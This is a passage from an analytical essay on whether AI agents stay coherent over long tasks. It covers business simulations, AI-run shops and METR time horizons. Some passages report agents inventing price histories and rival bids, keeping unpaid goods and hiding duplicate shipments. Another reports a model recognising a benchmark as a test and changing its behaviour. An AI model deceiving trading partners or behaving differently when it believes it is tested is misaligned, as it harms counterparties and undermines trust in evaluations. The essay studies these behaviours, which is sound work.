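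The model made more mistakes about repeats late in the run, but it was no worse at spotting a record it had seen 5 or 40 steps earlier. It struggled with repeats from 150 or more steps back, and it began to report new records as old, with one such false alarm among 3,860 new records in the first half and 39 among 3,740 in the second. The risk rose mainly where the job gave the model more to remember over time. Running a shop does this too, because suppliers, prices and promises accumulate.

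In their running-total experiment, Sinha and colleagues found that a model's own earlier mistakes also raise its risk of failure. They report the same effect in more realistic agent tests, including one where the agent shops on a simulated website. But the models that reasoned before answering did not show the effect in the running-total task, so the finding may have little relevance to the best current agents.

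The largest of these studies found no single pattern. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, drew Kaplan–Meier curves for 84,540 runs with eight models, mostly small or old. They borrowed a psychology experiment in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. The agents had 20 chances to eat or wait, and eating counted as failure.

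About 6% of agents ate at the first step, and about 18% had eaten by the end. Later failures averaged roughly 0.7% per step, so the risk was about nine times as high at the start. Much of this drop could come from the most impatient agents eating early and dropping out of the count, because the total combines different models and instructions. At any given step, the odds of eating were nearly nine times as high for agents playing a child as for agents playing an adult.

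The risk curves also differed between models. GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat risk, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek 3.1 failed mostly at the start, and Llama 3.1 8B had an early and a late peak. Bogdanov and colleagues don't offer the task as a stand-in for real work. An agent that eats the marshmallow has reversed its decision, which is quite different from losing track of a delivery.

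### Data that would settle the question

All these runs are very short compared with a job that lasts months. For tasks like METR's, Zhao suggests giving agents the same task at several lengths, with many runs at each length. An agent might do the first quarter of a software project, then the first half, then all of it. The difficulty would then no longer depend on which tasks happened to be long.

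To estimate k for a role, researchers could run many copies of one agent in the same simulated business until each one failed. If every run continues to failure, the standard error of k is about 0.78 × k divided by the square root of the number of failures. Telling a k of 1 from a k of 0.6 with reasonable confidence would take at least 15 failures, and more if many runs ended before the agent failed. With current models that might mean simulating several years, since the best ones now get through a full year of Vending-Bench every time. A stricter definition of failure would produce results sooner.

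Even then, a falling hazard would be ambiguous, because identical copies soon end up in different situations. One might find a good supplier in its first week, while another writes a wrong price in its notes. If the unlucky ones fail early, the overall risk drops even though no agent has improved. Measuring the time between failures helps because it compares an agent with itself. If an agent slips on days 4, 13 and 27, it has gone 4, 9 and then 14 days without a slip, and the loss of weaker agents can't explain the growing gaps. A few gaps could still lengthen by chance, so the pattern would have to appear in many runs.

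If the risk of failure rises over time, the cause could be the agent or the job. Handing copies of the surviving runs to fresh agents, as in the proposed test of learning on the job, would help show which. If the fresh agents failed less often than the old ones, something in the old agents' history would be raising the risk. If both failed equally often, but more often than agents did in the first weeks, the business itself would have become harder to run.

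## What holds agents back in year-long business simulations

The early Vending-Bench agents did badly because they collapsed. The best agents now get through a full simulated year, but they still finish with far less money than people or well-designed programs can make. They may be losing coherence, which would support the view that staying coherent is a separate capability. They may instead start with a weak strategy, or start reasonably well and then fail to learn. Either would support the view that agents lack judgment and the ability to learn on the job.

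### Five simulations

A year-long run of Vending-Bench 2 takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Some suppliers try to cheat the agent, others go out of business, and unhappy customers demand refunds. GPT-6 Astra led the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* on 23 September 2026, with an average of $15,515 over five runs. A day later, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) ranked GPT-6 Sol second, with $14,428 over six runs. According to Epoch AI, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could make roughly $63,000, about four times GPT-6 Astra's average.

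The $63,000 is an estimate of what a strong strategy could earn, not a result a person achieved. It is probably a demanding standard, since the one person who played the original Vending-Bench, under somewhat different rules, earned money far more slowly.

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with people at running a simulated online store that orders each item from a supplier after a customer buys it. The products and demand came from real records of 98,843 items on a Chinese wholesale site. The paper tested eight models in two scaffolds, with three runs of 365 simulated days for each pairing. The best pairing, Qwen3.7-Max in the Hermes scaffold, averaged 27.3% of what three people made, none of whom had run an online store before.

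The other simulations had no human players. *CEO-BENCH* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) put 16 models in charge of a software company for 500 simulated days. *YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a startup with eight employees, and each agent could see only its last 20 turns and a notebook it wrote itself. *Business Arena* (Pan, Lian and colleagues, 2026) had 15 models run a shop that sells across borders. Its 30 simulated days include a full year of seasons and festivals.

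| Simulation | Runs | Starting money | Best agent | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vending-Bench 2 | 5 or 6 per model | $500 | $15,515 (average) | About $63,000, estimated for a strong human strategy |
| MerchantBench | 48 | 3,000 yuan | 59,460 yuan (average) | 217,610 yuan, average of three people |
| CEO-Bench | 48 | $1 million | $12.6 million (best run) | $15.8 million, a simple rule-based program |
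| YC-Bench | 36 | $200,000 | $1.27 million (average) | No human result |
| Business Arena | 150 | $80,000 | $188,488 (average) | $436,195, a program designed by experts |

The two programs had an advantage over the agents. Chen and colleagues tried many versions of their rules in the simulator and kept the most profitable one, whereas an agent has to find a strategy during the run. Pan and colleagues' program uses only information the agents could also see, but its designers could presumably refine it between runs.

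### Operational and strategic coherence

Shi and colleagues divide long-term coherence into operational and strategic coherence. Operational coherence means continuing to act and to follow up on earlier decisions, so an agent that stops checking its orders has lost it. Strategic coherence means holding on to the goal while changing course as evidence comes in. An agent can check its orders every day and still have lost strategic coherence if it keeps selling a product that customers keep returning.

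Many agents in MerchantBench gradually did less. They had a chance to act every 12 simulated hours, and the human participants used every one. In the simpler of the two scaffolds, Qwen3.7-Max used 68% of its chances in one quarter of the year but 23% in a later one. One Kimi K2.6 agent decided on day 104 that its store could not recover, then did nothing in 355 of its remaining 523 chances. These cases resemble the long stretches of waiting in the original Vending-Bench, and they support the view that coherence is a separate capability.

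Inactivity doesn't explain most of the gap with humans, though. GPT-5.6 Sol, in the simpler scaffold, used over 99% of its chances to act even in its least active month, yet it made 19% of the human average. Qwen3.7-Max in Hermes made more than any other pairing of model and scaffold, though it used just 22% of its chances in its least active month. A simple program that checked the store every day made 24,480 yuan, which was more than six of the 16 pairings made but 11% of the human average.

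The people did better because they sold more. They and the best pairing both kept about 50 products on offer, and the agent made more profit per order, roughly 29 yuan compared with 23, but the people had nearly five times as many orders. They weren't especially careful, since about one in eight of their orders went wrong, which is in the middle of the agents' range. These figures suggest that the agents mostly chose the wrong products or charged too much, which is a strategic weakness.

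Shi and colleagues also describe a memory error. On day 282 of one run, Qwen3.7-Max wrongly concluded that the simulation would end on day 285. It stopped filling empty places in its store, although 83 days remained, and corrected itself only after day 285 had passed. Winding down would have been sensible with three days left, so the fault was in the agent's memory, much as the early Vending-Bench agents were wrong about their deliveries. Shi and colleagues nevertheless discuss it under strategic coherence, because a small error had turned into a policy. The mistake probably lost the store little money, since it lasted only a few days.

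A Claude Opus 4.8 agent made a much longer-lasting error when it decided that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. Demand for each product is independent in this simulation, so removing one only lost the store that product's sales. The store shrank from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322.

Over three runs, Opus 4.8 made 261 entries in its memory, where it marked its theories as validated or rejected. Its theory about removing products was plausible and might be true of some real stores, but Opus 4.8 could have tested it by relisting a few products for a month and comparing total sales. This error favours the view that agents lack judgment and learning, because the agent remembered its theory for months without finding out that it was false.

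### Weak strategy from the start

If agents did badly mainly because they lost coherence over time, they should do much better in shorter runs. Chen and colleagues cut CEO-Bench to 50 days and told the agents about the new deadline. No model they tested finished with more than its starting $1 million. This suggests weak strategy, but research and advertising take weeks to pay back in this simulation, so even a good plan might lose money over 50 days.

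The difference between strong and weak agents also appeared early. Chen and colleagues had agents predict each week their cash balance four weeks later. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20, which later went bankrupt in every run. In YC-Bench, the best agents had pulled ahead after about 60 days. They had concentrated on one or two clients, and a client that trusts the startup gives it jobs that take less work.

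The rule-based program in CEO-Bench is stronger evidence. It fixes its prices and usage limits, concentrates on a few groups of customers, and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use. It made more money than any agent while adapting very little, so a good plan on the first day would have been enough to beat them all. However, Chen and colleagues had searched for the best rules beforehand, an advantage that a person starting the company for the first time would not have had.

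Pan and colleagues measured the value of particular decisions by changing one part of a program's behaviour at a time. Choosing products based on evidence of demand added $63,600 to the program's final worth, compared with the better of two careless alternatives. Setting prices that covered all costs without driving buyers away added $50,300. Answering customers well added only $5,600. Claude Opus 4.8 turned 84% of customer inquiries into sales, the highest share of any model, but was well behind the leaders in total profit.

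Weaker agents failed at the valuable decisions in different ways. Qwen3.7-Max, the best earner in MerchantBench, invested only 22% of its starting money in Business Arena. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 recognised that costs varied between countries but set a single price for each product, and 98 of its 142 orders sold below cost. The agent already knew about the cost differences, so better market research alone wouldn't have helped. Pan and colleagues treat acting on an insight as a separate capability from planning.

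GPT-5.6 Sol's results in CEO-Bench are harder to explain by a lack of strategic ability. It made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt at around day 190 in the other two. All three runs used the same random seed for the simulated market, so differences in the model's own choices must account for most of the gap. Qwen3.7-Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 each survived all three runs, but even their best runs ended with less than half the starting money.

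Chen and colleagues compare models mainly by their best runs, so their headline results measure something close to peak ability. GPT-5.6 Sol could find a winning strategy but did not reliably avoid ruinous decisions, which fits the view that errors compound. Someone who had to rely on a single run might prefer an agent with more modest results that stays solvent.

### Notes and learning during the year

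YC-Bench partly tests whether agents learn from experience. About a third of its clients are dishonest. After an agent accepts a job from one of them, the work grows to at least three times the advertised amount, which makes the deadline nearly impossible to meet. Nothing identifies these clients directly, so an agent has to notice which clients its failed jobs have in common.

The three best models, Claude Opus 4.6, GLM-5 and GPT-5.4, wrote down which clients to avoid, and they accepted dishonest clients' jobs about a quarter as often as the next-best model did. Opus 4.6 had usually identified those clients by about turn 25, and it could still consult its notes on them long after the original failures were no longer in its context. This supports the view that good records can provide continuity. In two thirds of all runs, however, the agent never wrote in its notebook about avoiding any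 client.

Agents also didn't always follow the lessons in their notebooks. At turn 7 of one run, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote down a correct formula for whether it could finish a job in time, along with a rule to take one job at a time. At turn 8 it accepted four jobs without inspecting any of them. The notebook appears in the model's instructions on every turn, so the rule was in Sonnet 4.6's input when it accepted those jobs. In August of one simulated year, even Opus 4.6 accepted a job from a client on its own blacklist.

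He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. They conclude that long-term coherence is a series of stages in which an agent must notice, record, retrieve and act on information. The Sonnet example is weaker evidence than it looks, because the standard instructions told agents to "Run multiple tasks concurrently when possible." Sonnet's own rule contradicted that instruction, so it may have broken the rule in order to obey the instruction. If Sonnet did fail to act consistently, it did so after only eight turns, so a short test could have revealed the weakness.

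Showing agents more of their history helped only up to a point. When He and colleagues increased the visible history from 20 turns to as many as 50 for four models, three did best at 30 turns and one at 20. All four did worse beyond their best setting, so forgetting can't be the whole problem.

CEO-Bench goes further and clears the agent's history at the start of every simulated week, leaving only its instructions and a memory file it can edit. This is one half of the experiment suggested earlier, in which a new manager takes over each week and works only from the records. Claude Fable 5 was still revising its plans late in its best run, which ended with $12.6 million, so weekly handovers don't prevent an agent from sustaining a strategy.

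There is no matching test in which the same agent keeps its history throughout. Chen and colleagues tried Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, and both made less money. But those scaffolds also led the agents to take far fewer turns per simulated day, so the comparison is weak evidence about memory.

The weekly clearing may also be relevant to why Claude Opus 4.8 did much worse than Opus 4.7 in Vending-Bench 2. In CEO-Bench, Opus 4.8's best run ended with $2.4 million and Opus 4.7's with $71,000. We would expect this reversal if repeated compaction had hurt Opus 4.8 in Vending-Bench 2, but the evidence is weak because each model had only three runs and went bankrupt in one of them.

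MerchantBench provides the clearest sign that people learn more than agents. In June, the first month, the average product in the people's stores was in only slightly higher demand than the typical product in the catalogue. By December and January, it was in higher demand than 80% of the catalogue. As their cash grew, the people tried more expensive goods, and when those sold poorly, they went back to some cheaper ones. Agents improved less, or less consistently, and several stayed in much the same price range all year.

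This supports the view that agents fail to learn on the job, though three people are a small sample. Some of the people's improvement may have come from what they already knew about winter shopping. But the agents probably knew this too, and they could read the same daily market reports, so knowledge alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

Agents in Hermes could also turn their experience into written guides, which they did in 17 of 24 runs. Seven of the eight models earned more in Hermes than in the simpler scaffold, and the average gain was 53%. The exception, Kimi K2.6, wrote a guide in every run but earned slightly less. Hermes also added tools for planning and running code, so the guides may account for only part of the gain.

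Business Arena could test learning more directly. Pan and colleagues can save an agent's history, its files and the exact state of the market, then continue from there with a different model or a different decision. They could use the same method to compare experienced and fresh agents, as proposed earlier.

### What the simulations reward

The goal in a simulation can differ from that of a real business. CEO-Bench scores only the cash left at the end. Claude Opus 4.8 had no customers left partway through its best run, which still produced the third-highest result, and GPT-5.6 Sol had none by day 420 of its best run, which produced the second-highest. Letting the customers go may have been a sound way to maximise final cash, but it would be a disaster for an owner who wanted the company to continue.

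In Vending-Bench 2, a language model plays the suppliers. Chen and colleagues point out that such a supplier may reward promises no real one would believe. Andon Labs found that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for, Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories when bargaining, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments. Claude Opus 5 made up bids from rival suppliers during the runs that earned it $11,182, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026). Real suppliers could sue such a customer or stop trading with it, so some of these profits might not be possible outside the simulation.

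An agent that recognises the simulation can also do worse. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, reports that Claude Fable 5.2 finished only 12th on Vending-Bench 2. The model identified the simulation as a test and recalled details from the benchmark's paper. It treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and a customer's complaint as an exam question. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. If suspicion caused this caution, the low score is weak evidence of how Fable 5.2 would run a real shop. But the simulation contains dishonest suppliers, so some of the suspicion was justified.

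The rankings also change from one simulation to another. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average in Business Arena but went bankrupt in two of its three YC-Bench runs. It wrote almost nothing in its YC-Bench notebook, which was its only memory of anything more than 20 turns old. Business Arena let it keep files and write programs, and it wrote a program that adjusted prices for each country's costs. These results make it hard to treat success at running a business as a stable trait of a model, because that success depends so much on the kind of business and the scaffold.

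### Project Vend and Andon Labs' real shops

Real shops avoid the problem of artificial rules, but they are harder to compare. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic and Andon Labs nicknamed Claudius, ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and its worst drop came from buying a lot of metal cubes and selling them below cost.

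Claudius also gave Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. When an employee questioned this, Claudius agreed and announced that it would stop offering discount codes, but Anthropic reports that Claudius was offering them again within days. Like Claude Sonnet 4.6 in YC-Bench, it reached a sensible conclusion and didn't stick to it. Poor judgment explains the original discount, but offering it again looks more like a failure of coherence or learning.

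Andon Labs then put agents in charge of more vending machines. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) lists seven machines, six different models and more than $14,000 in total sales, but doesn't give the profit. The agents chose the products, prices and suppliers. People from Andon Labs helped with ordering and physical jobs such as restocking, on request and for a fee. The sales therefore show that agents could make the decisions for a small shop, but not that they could run one without human help.

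Customers caused trouble that the simulations mostly leave out. At the Wall Street Journal's offices, an agent ran a large vending kiosk with $1,000 while a second agent acted as chief executive. Futurism reports that the kiosk ended in financial ruin after the agent ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish. According to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), the newspaper's reporters had persuaded the agent to give away its entire stock. The agent's judgment failed under pressure from people who were trying to make it fail, and adding a second agent as a supervisor did not prevent this.

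*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how Andon Labs moved on to whole shops and cafes within about a year of Project Vend. Its San Francisco store has a three-year lease and human employees who do the physical work, so an agent can manage it. The results have been poor so far. In September 2026, Slashdot summarised a local reporter's visit to the store under a headline about its lack of customers, lack of useful goods and rapid losses. One visit is limited evidence, but these complaints concern strategy, specifically what the store sells and whether anyone wants it.

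Choosing what to sell is also the main problem in Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, where agents invent online businesses and try to make a profit from real customers. The agents could build working websites, but few people wanted what they offered. In early December 2026, the benchmark's page listed 15 businesses, including one that prints funeral programmes. Together they had made 12 sales and lost about $2,700, and ten had sold nothing.

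Many new businesses run by people also lose money at first, and a bad location can make even a well-run shop fail. A second shop with a human manager, the same budget and a similar location would help separate the agent's mistakes from the ordinary difficulty of starting a business.

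## Whether success on bounded tasks predicts success in an open-ended role

Nearly all published measurements of agents cover tasks that a person has already chosen and described, but in most jobs choosing the tasks is part of the work. Andon Labs' agents, for example, could build a website but rarely found a business worth running. An employer considering an agent for an office job has a similar worry, that the agent could do assigned tasks but not decide well which tasks to do.

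### What a role adds to its tasks

In March 2025 Kwa and colleagues wrote that agents couldn't reliably do even relatively low-skill work such as that of a remote executive assistant. Yet most of an assistant's tasks are short. Booking a flight or moving a meeting takes a few minutes, and an agent that can do days of engineering could surely do either on a good attempt.

The assistant also has to find work that nobody has assigned, such as noticing that a passport expires a week before a trip. When several things need doing at once, the assistant has to know that the investor's call matters more than the dentist's. Telling a caller that the boss will ring back on Thursday creates an obligation that lasts until then. Much of the job depends on knowing the firm, for example that the finance director ignores email but always answers the phone. Some callers will pretend they already have an appointment.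 And because the job never finishes, a shortcut the assistant takes in March may still cause trouble in June.

METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task. By the same rule, a year of flight bookings is a short task done many times, since a different stranger could make each booking. Remembering what a boss has promised to whom is much harder to divide among strangers.

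Most jobs seem to mix the two. They contain many short tasks that a stranger could do, and a smaller amount of knowledge and obligation that connects those tasks. The time it takes to brief a stranger on the next task is a rough guide to where a job falls. A job resembles the thousand maths problems if a temp can start after a one-minute explanation, and is closer to debugging a complex system if the explanation takes longer than the task.

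A time horizon is relevant mainly to the short tasks within a role. If each one takes ten minutes, an agent with a horizon of several days has far more ability than each task requires. The horizon doesn't measure how well the agent handles the connections between tasks, because METR starts every task afresh and puts the necessary background in the instructions.

### The horizon record

People often read METR's chart as a forecast about jobs. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople keep reposting it, often to suggest that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers.

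The growth has certainly been fast. GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes, and between 2019 and 2025 the longest horizons doubled about every seven months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the original study by Kwa and colleagues, put OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. Later models went well beyond that:

| Model | When METR added it | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
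|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 50 minutes | – |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

On the longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November 2026, the newest models have time horizons of about a working week. These horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold each year. In January, Cotra had guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, with a one-in-five chance of more than 40 hours.

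The estimates from early 2026 are very uncertain because METR had few long tasks. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January had 228 tasks, of which 31 took people eight hours or more. Only five of those 31 had measured human times. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* notes that only five tasks in the suite took 16 hours or longer.

METR calculates an interval by drawing task families at random, then tasks within them, then attempts at each task, and refitting the curve to each sample. When only a few tasks determine the far end of the curve, leaving one out can change the horizon greatly. Claude Opus 4.6's interval runs from less than a working day to more than a week and a half of work. METR (2026) acknowledged in its February progress report that the strongest models had nearly saturated the suite.

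The statistical critics of October and November 2026 mostly questioned individual horizons and left the growth rate alone. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI from the results of 26 models, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with human time. In their model,

difficulty = f(human time) + family effect + task effect

The curve f is one they fitted to the data, the family effect is a difference that similar tasks share, and the task effect is specific to one task. They don't challenge the exponential growth, and they found that the time a task takes humans is a good guide to its difficulty overall, except in the flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes.

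METR's 228 tasks belong to 79 families, so families that suit an agent partly offset those that don't. Most of a job's tasks may come from just one or two families, with little to offset them. An agent could therefore be much better or worse at a job than its horizon suggests, even if the job consisted entirely of bounded tasks.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis. Horizons rose by 28% to 47% after counting people who had tried a task and failed, because times from successful attempts alone underestimate how long a task takes a typical person. Whether stronger people attempted the harder tasks remains untested. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than METR's chart suggests.

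Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026) that no measure of AI capability has units of constant size, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. Going from a 20-hour horizon to a 40-hour one might bring an agent much closer to holding a job, or hardly closer at all. The speed-up may also be narrower than the chart suggests, since Epoch AI found it mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer, and cautioned that progress in other work may not have sped up as much.

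### Why an eight-hour horizon is not a day's work

METR itself rejects the idea that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could do an employee's day of work. One reason is that the people it timed were new to each task. They were skilled, with about five years of relevant experience on average, but they didn't know the project. METR compares them to new hires or freelance contractors.

Suppose an employee who knows a program well can fix a fault in an hour, while an equally skilled contractor would need eight, mostly to learn how the program works. METR would time someone like the contractor and call this an eight-hour task. An agent that can do it can do work that takes the employee one hour.

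This disadvantage might shrink quickly in a real job, because an agent can read a firm's documents and code much faster than a new hire can. But it would still have to learn from experience anything that nobody had written down, such as the fact that the finance director ignores email.

An agent's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. An agent with a 40-hour horizon in software could have a horizon a thousand times shorter, under two and a half minutes, in another kind of work. An assistant's job could easily include both.

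METR's last reason is that real work is messier. Most jobs involve other people and can't be scored by a program. METR found that agents did worse on its messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of using automatic tests. For example, code might pass every test but still be too confusing for a colleague to maintain.

### Success rates inside OpenAI and Google

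AI companies can measure agents on messy, real work because their own staff delegate tasks to them every day. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October agents had completed without help 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) presented the result as a sign that AI development could speed up.

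If success at OpenAI followed a curve like METR's, with the slope of 0.7 from the earlier example, this rise would mean the horizon had doubled about one and a half times in seven months, or once every 4.7 months. That is somewhat slower than on METR's tasks. A flatter curve would imply faster growth.

Results varied a lot with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25% of the time at writing code that serves models to users. The monitoring result is a little surprising, because that task looks more like a continuing responsibility and involves long waits, which the early vending agents handled badly. But a researcher can say in advance what to watch for, and when a run is failing, the problem is often visible in the measurements. Serving code has to fit a large system that other people keep changing, so knowledge of the firm probably matters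 more.

Even these are bounded tasks. A researcher noticed that each one needed doing, decided it was worth doing and described it to the agent. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier post with the same main title, said that the company's "research intern" does well-defined tasks under human direction. People still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI's researchers used agents more across the stages of research between January and August, but still rarely used them for high-level planning. Agents may be bad at planning, or researchers may prefer to keep the most interesting part of the job. OpenAI's success rates don't show which explanation is right, because they cover only the tasks researchers chose to delegate.

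Google published comparable figures in the model card for Gemini 4 Argon. Having data from two companies made it possible to compare horizons at work with horizons on benchmarks.

### Naam's comparison

The writer Ramez Naam made that comparison in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), a few days after OpenAI published its figures. He calculated that at 80% success, benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's, and concluded that METR's chart and the forecasts that extend it badly overstate what AI can do at work.

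An internal horizon is a time horizon for the tasks that a company's staff delegate to agents. Naam didn't have a METR measurement for every model to compare with the internal horizons, so he estimated METR horizons from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For the ratios of 33 and 41, he used the estimates for the models behind the companies' figures.

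Naam also estimated that the best 80% horizon of any model on 1 September was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. If he used the same internal figures throughout, the matched benchmark horizons were both between six and seven hours.

The ratio therefore changes about fourfold depending on the benchmark figure, and 26.7 hours looks too high. If the newest models' 50% horizon is a working week, and 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, METR's November results imply that the best 80% horizon is around eight hours. That is fairly close to Naam's matched estimates, so the ratios of 33 and 41 are better to use.

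The gap is also smaller at 50% success. OpenAI's 46% success rate on tasks of two to four hours suggests a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, while the matched benchmark horizon would be about 33 hours, roughly 15 times as long. OpenAI's 50% horizon is more than ten times its 80% horizon, compared with about five times in METR's data, so its agents must fail unusually often on short tasks.

Part of the reason could be that some delegated tasks are impossible. A researcher might ask an agent to reproduce a fault that a colleague fixed yesterday, or to use a machine it has no permission to access. METR repairs faulty tasks and has people check suspicious runs, so its suite should contain fewer impossible tasks. Naam lists such tasks among critics' objections to his comparison.

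A few impossible tasks can have an enormous effect on an 80% horizon. Consider the earlier agent with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.7, and suppose that a fixed share of tasks at every length is impossible:

| Share of tasks that are impossible | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16 hours | 4 hours |
| 10% | 13 hours | 2 hours |
| 15% | 11 hours | 1 hour |
| 19% | 10 hours | 13 minutes |
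| 20% | just under 10 hours | none |

With 15% of tasks impossible, the agent must succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, which it can do only if the tasks are much shorter. With 20% impossible, it would have to succeed on all the others, but the curve never reaches 100%. The agent's ability is the same in every row. Either impossible tasks or ordinary slips on easy ones could produce OpenAI's pattern, and readers could tell which only if OpenAI published what went wrong in the failed runs.

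A horizon of 9 or 12 minutes also falls within the range where Nguyen and Fithian found that the time a task takes a human hardly predicts its difficulty. If the same is true of OpenAI's work, a slight improvement in its agents could raise their 80% horizon from 12 minutes to 30 and cut the ratio from 33 to about 13.

The two sides of the ratio may also measure human time differently. METR's times come from people new to the task. If OpenAI's estimates are for a researcher who knows the company's code, the same work would count as shorter. The difference was eightfold in the earlier example of the employee and the contractor, but nobody has published a measurement of it for OpenAI's tasks.

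Researchers' choices about what to delegate could bias the success rate in either direction. They probably keep for themselves the tasks they expect an agent to fail, which makes agents look better than they would on a random sample of the work. But as agents improve, researchers hand over harder tasks. For example, agents might complete 60 of 100 three-hour tasks delegated in spring. By autumn, they might complete 80 of the same tasks, but only 20 of another 100 harder three-hour tasks that researchers have added. The success rate would fall from 60% to 50% even though the agents had improved.

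A changing mix of tasks could affect Naam's finding that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than benchmark trends would predict. The concern is realistic, since Help Net Security reports that researchers were giving agents more complex and longer-running tasks over much of 2026.

Success rates also depend on what counts as success. OpenAI's 46% counts only tasks that agents completed without help. A researcher who knows that they can step in later may write a one-line request, and useful work that needs a single correction then counts as a failure. METR's agents can't ask for help, but METR writes their instructions to be complete. On the other hand, a busy researcher may accept flawed work that a careful reviewer would reject, which would make the internal rates too high.

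The effects of these distortions multiply. If unfamiliarity with the work made METR's times four times too long, and impossible tasks made OpenAI's 80% horizon four times too short, the ratio of 33 would shrink to about two. These factors of four are hypothetical, and the real ones could be smaller, but the ratio is too sensitive to such distortions to measure how much benchmarks overstate ability.

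Naam's broader point still holds. Agents in a real job will get vague requests and impossible ones, and their colleagues will know things that they don't. An employer can't correct for those conditions the way a statistician can. Naam argues that benchmarks favour clear-cut tasks because a program has to be able to score them, and METR describes much the same limitation. His evidence therefore counts strongly against reading a 40-hour horizon as 40 hours of work that a manager can safely hand over, but less strongly against METR's measurements of its own tasks.

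The comparison also lacks a human baseline. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. OpenAI's researchers presumably do better on their own work, but they also ask colleagues for help and give up on ideas that don't work. Whether 46% is poor depends on what share of the same tasks a researcher would finish alone.

Anthropic may be different, as one objection to Naam's post suggests, but it hasn't published figures as detailed as OpenAI's. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study from November that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. Agents could produce a gain of that size by doing delegated tasks quickly, even if none of them could hold a researcher's job.

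### How to measure a role

A company could improve on the current figures fairly cheaply by choosing tasks at random. It would list everything a group of researchers worked on in a month, including the tasks they kept for themselves, and give a random sample to agents and to other researchers with the same instructions. This would remove the bias that comes from researchers choosing what to delegate, and it would supply the missing human baseline. It would still measure bounded tasks, because someone had already found and chosen the work on the list.

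Measuring a role requires leaving that part to the agent. An experiment might fill several similar assistant jobs for six months, some with agents and some with people new to the firm, and give them all the same access and the same manager. Researchers could then record:

- **Work found.** Researchers could plant needs that nobody mentions, such as a contract that renews in month four unless someone cancels it.
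- **Promises kept.** Every message that commits the firm to something would go on a list, and someone would check whether it happened on time.
- **Help needed.** Colleagues would log the hours they spend directing the assistant, checking its work and repairing mistakes.
- **Change over time.** Each measure would cover every month separately, so that learning or decline would be visible.
- **Later effects.** Customers and colleagues would give their opinion some months after the trial, when broken promises and bad decisions have had time to do damage.

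The hours of help are particularly important because they can cancel out the benefit of the work. If an agent does in a week what would take a person 35 hours, but colleagues spend 12 hours directing and checking it, the firm gains 23 hours. If the agent also sent a client a careless email that took 30 hours to put right, the week would be a net loss. The email would barely lower a success rate that gives every task equal weight.

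The main obstacle is cost. Suppose that 80% of people and 60% of agents would do the job acceptably for six months. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)²

That comes to 78 jobs for agents and 78 for people. Counting mistakes or hours of help would require fewer jobs than judging each job once as a whole, because every week would add information, though weeks in the same job tend to be similar.

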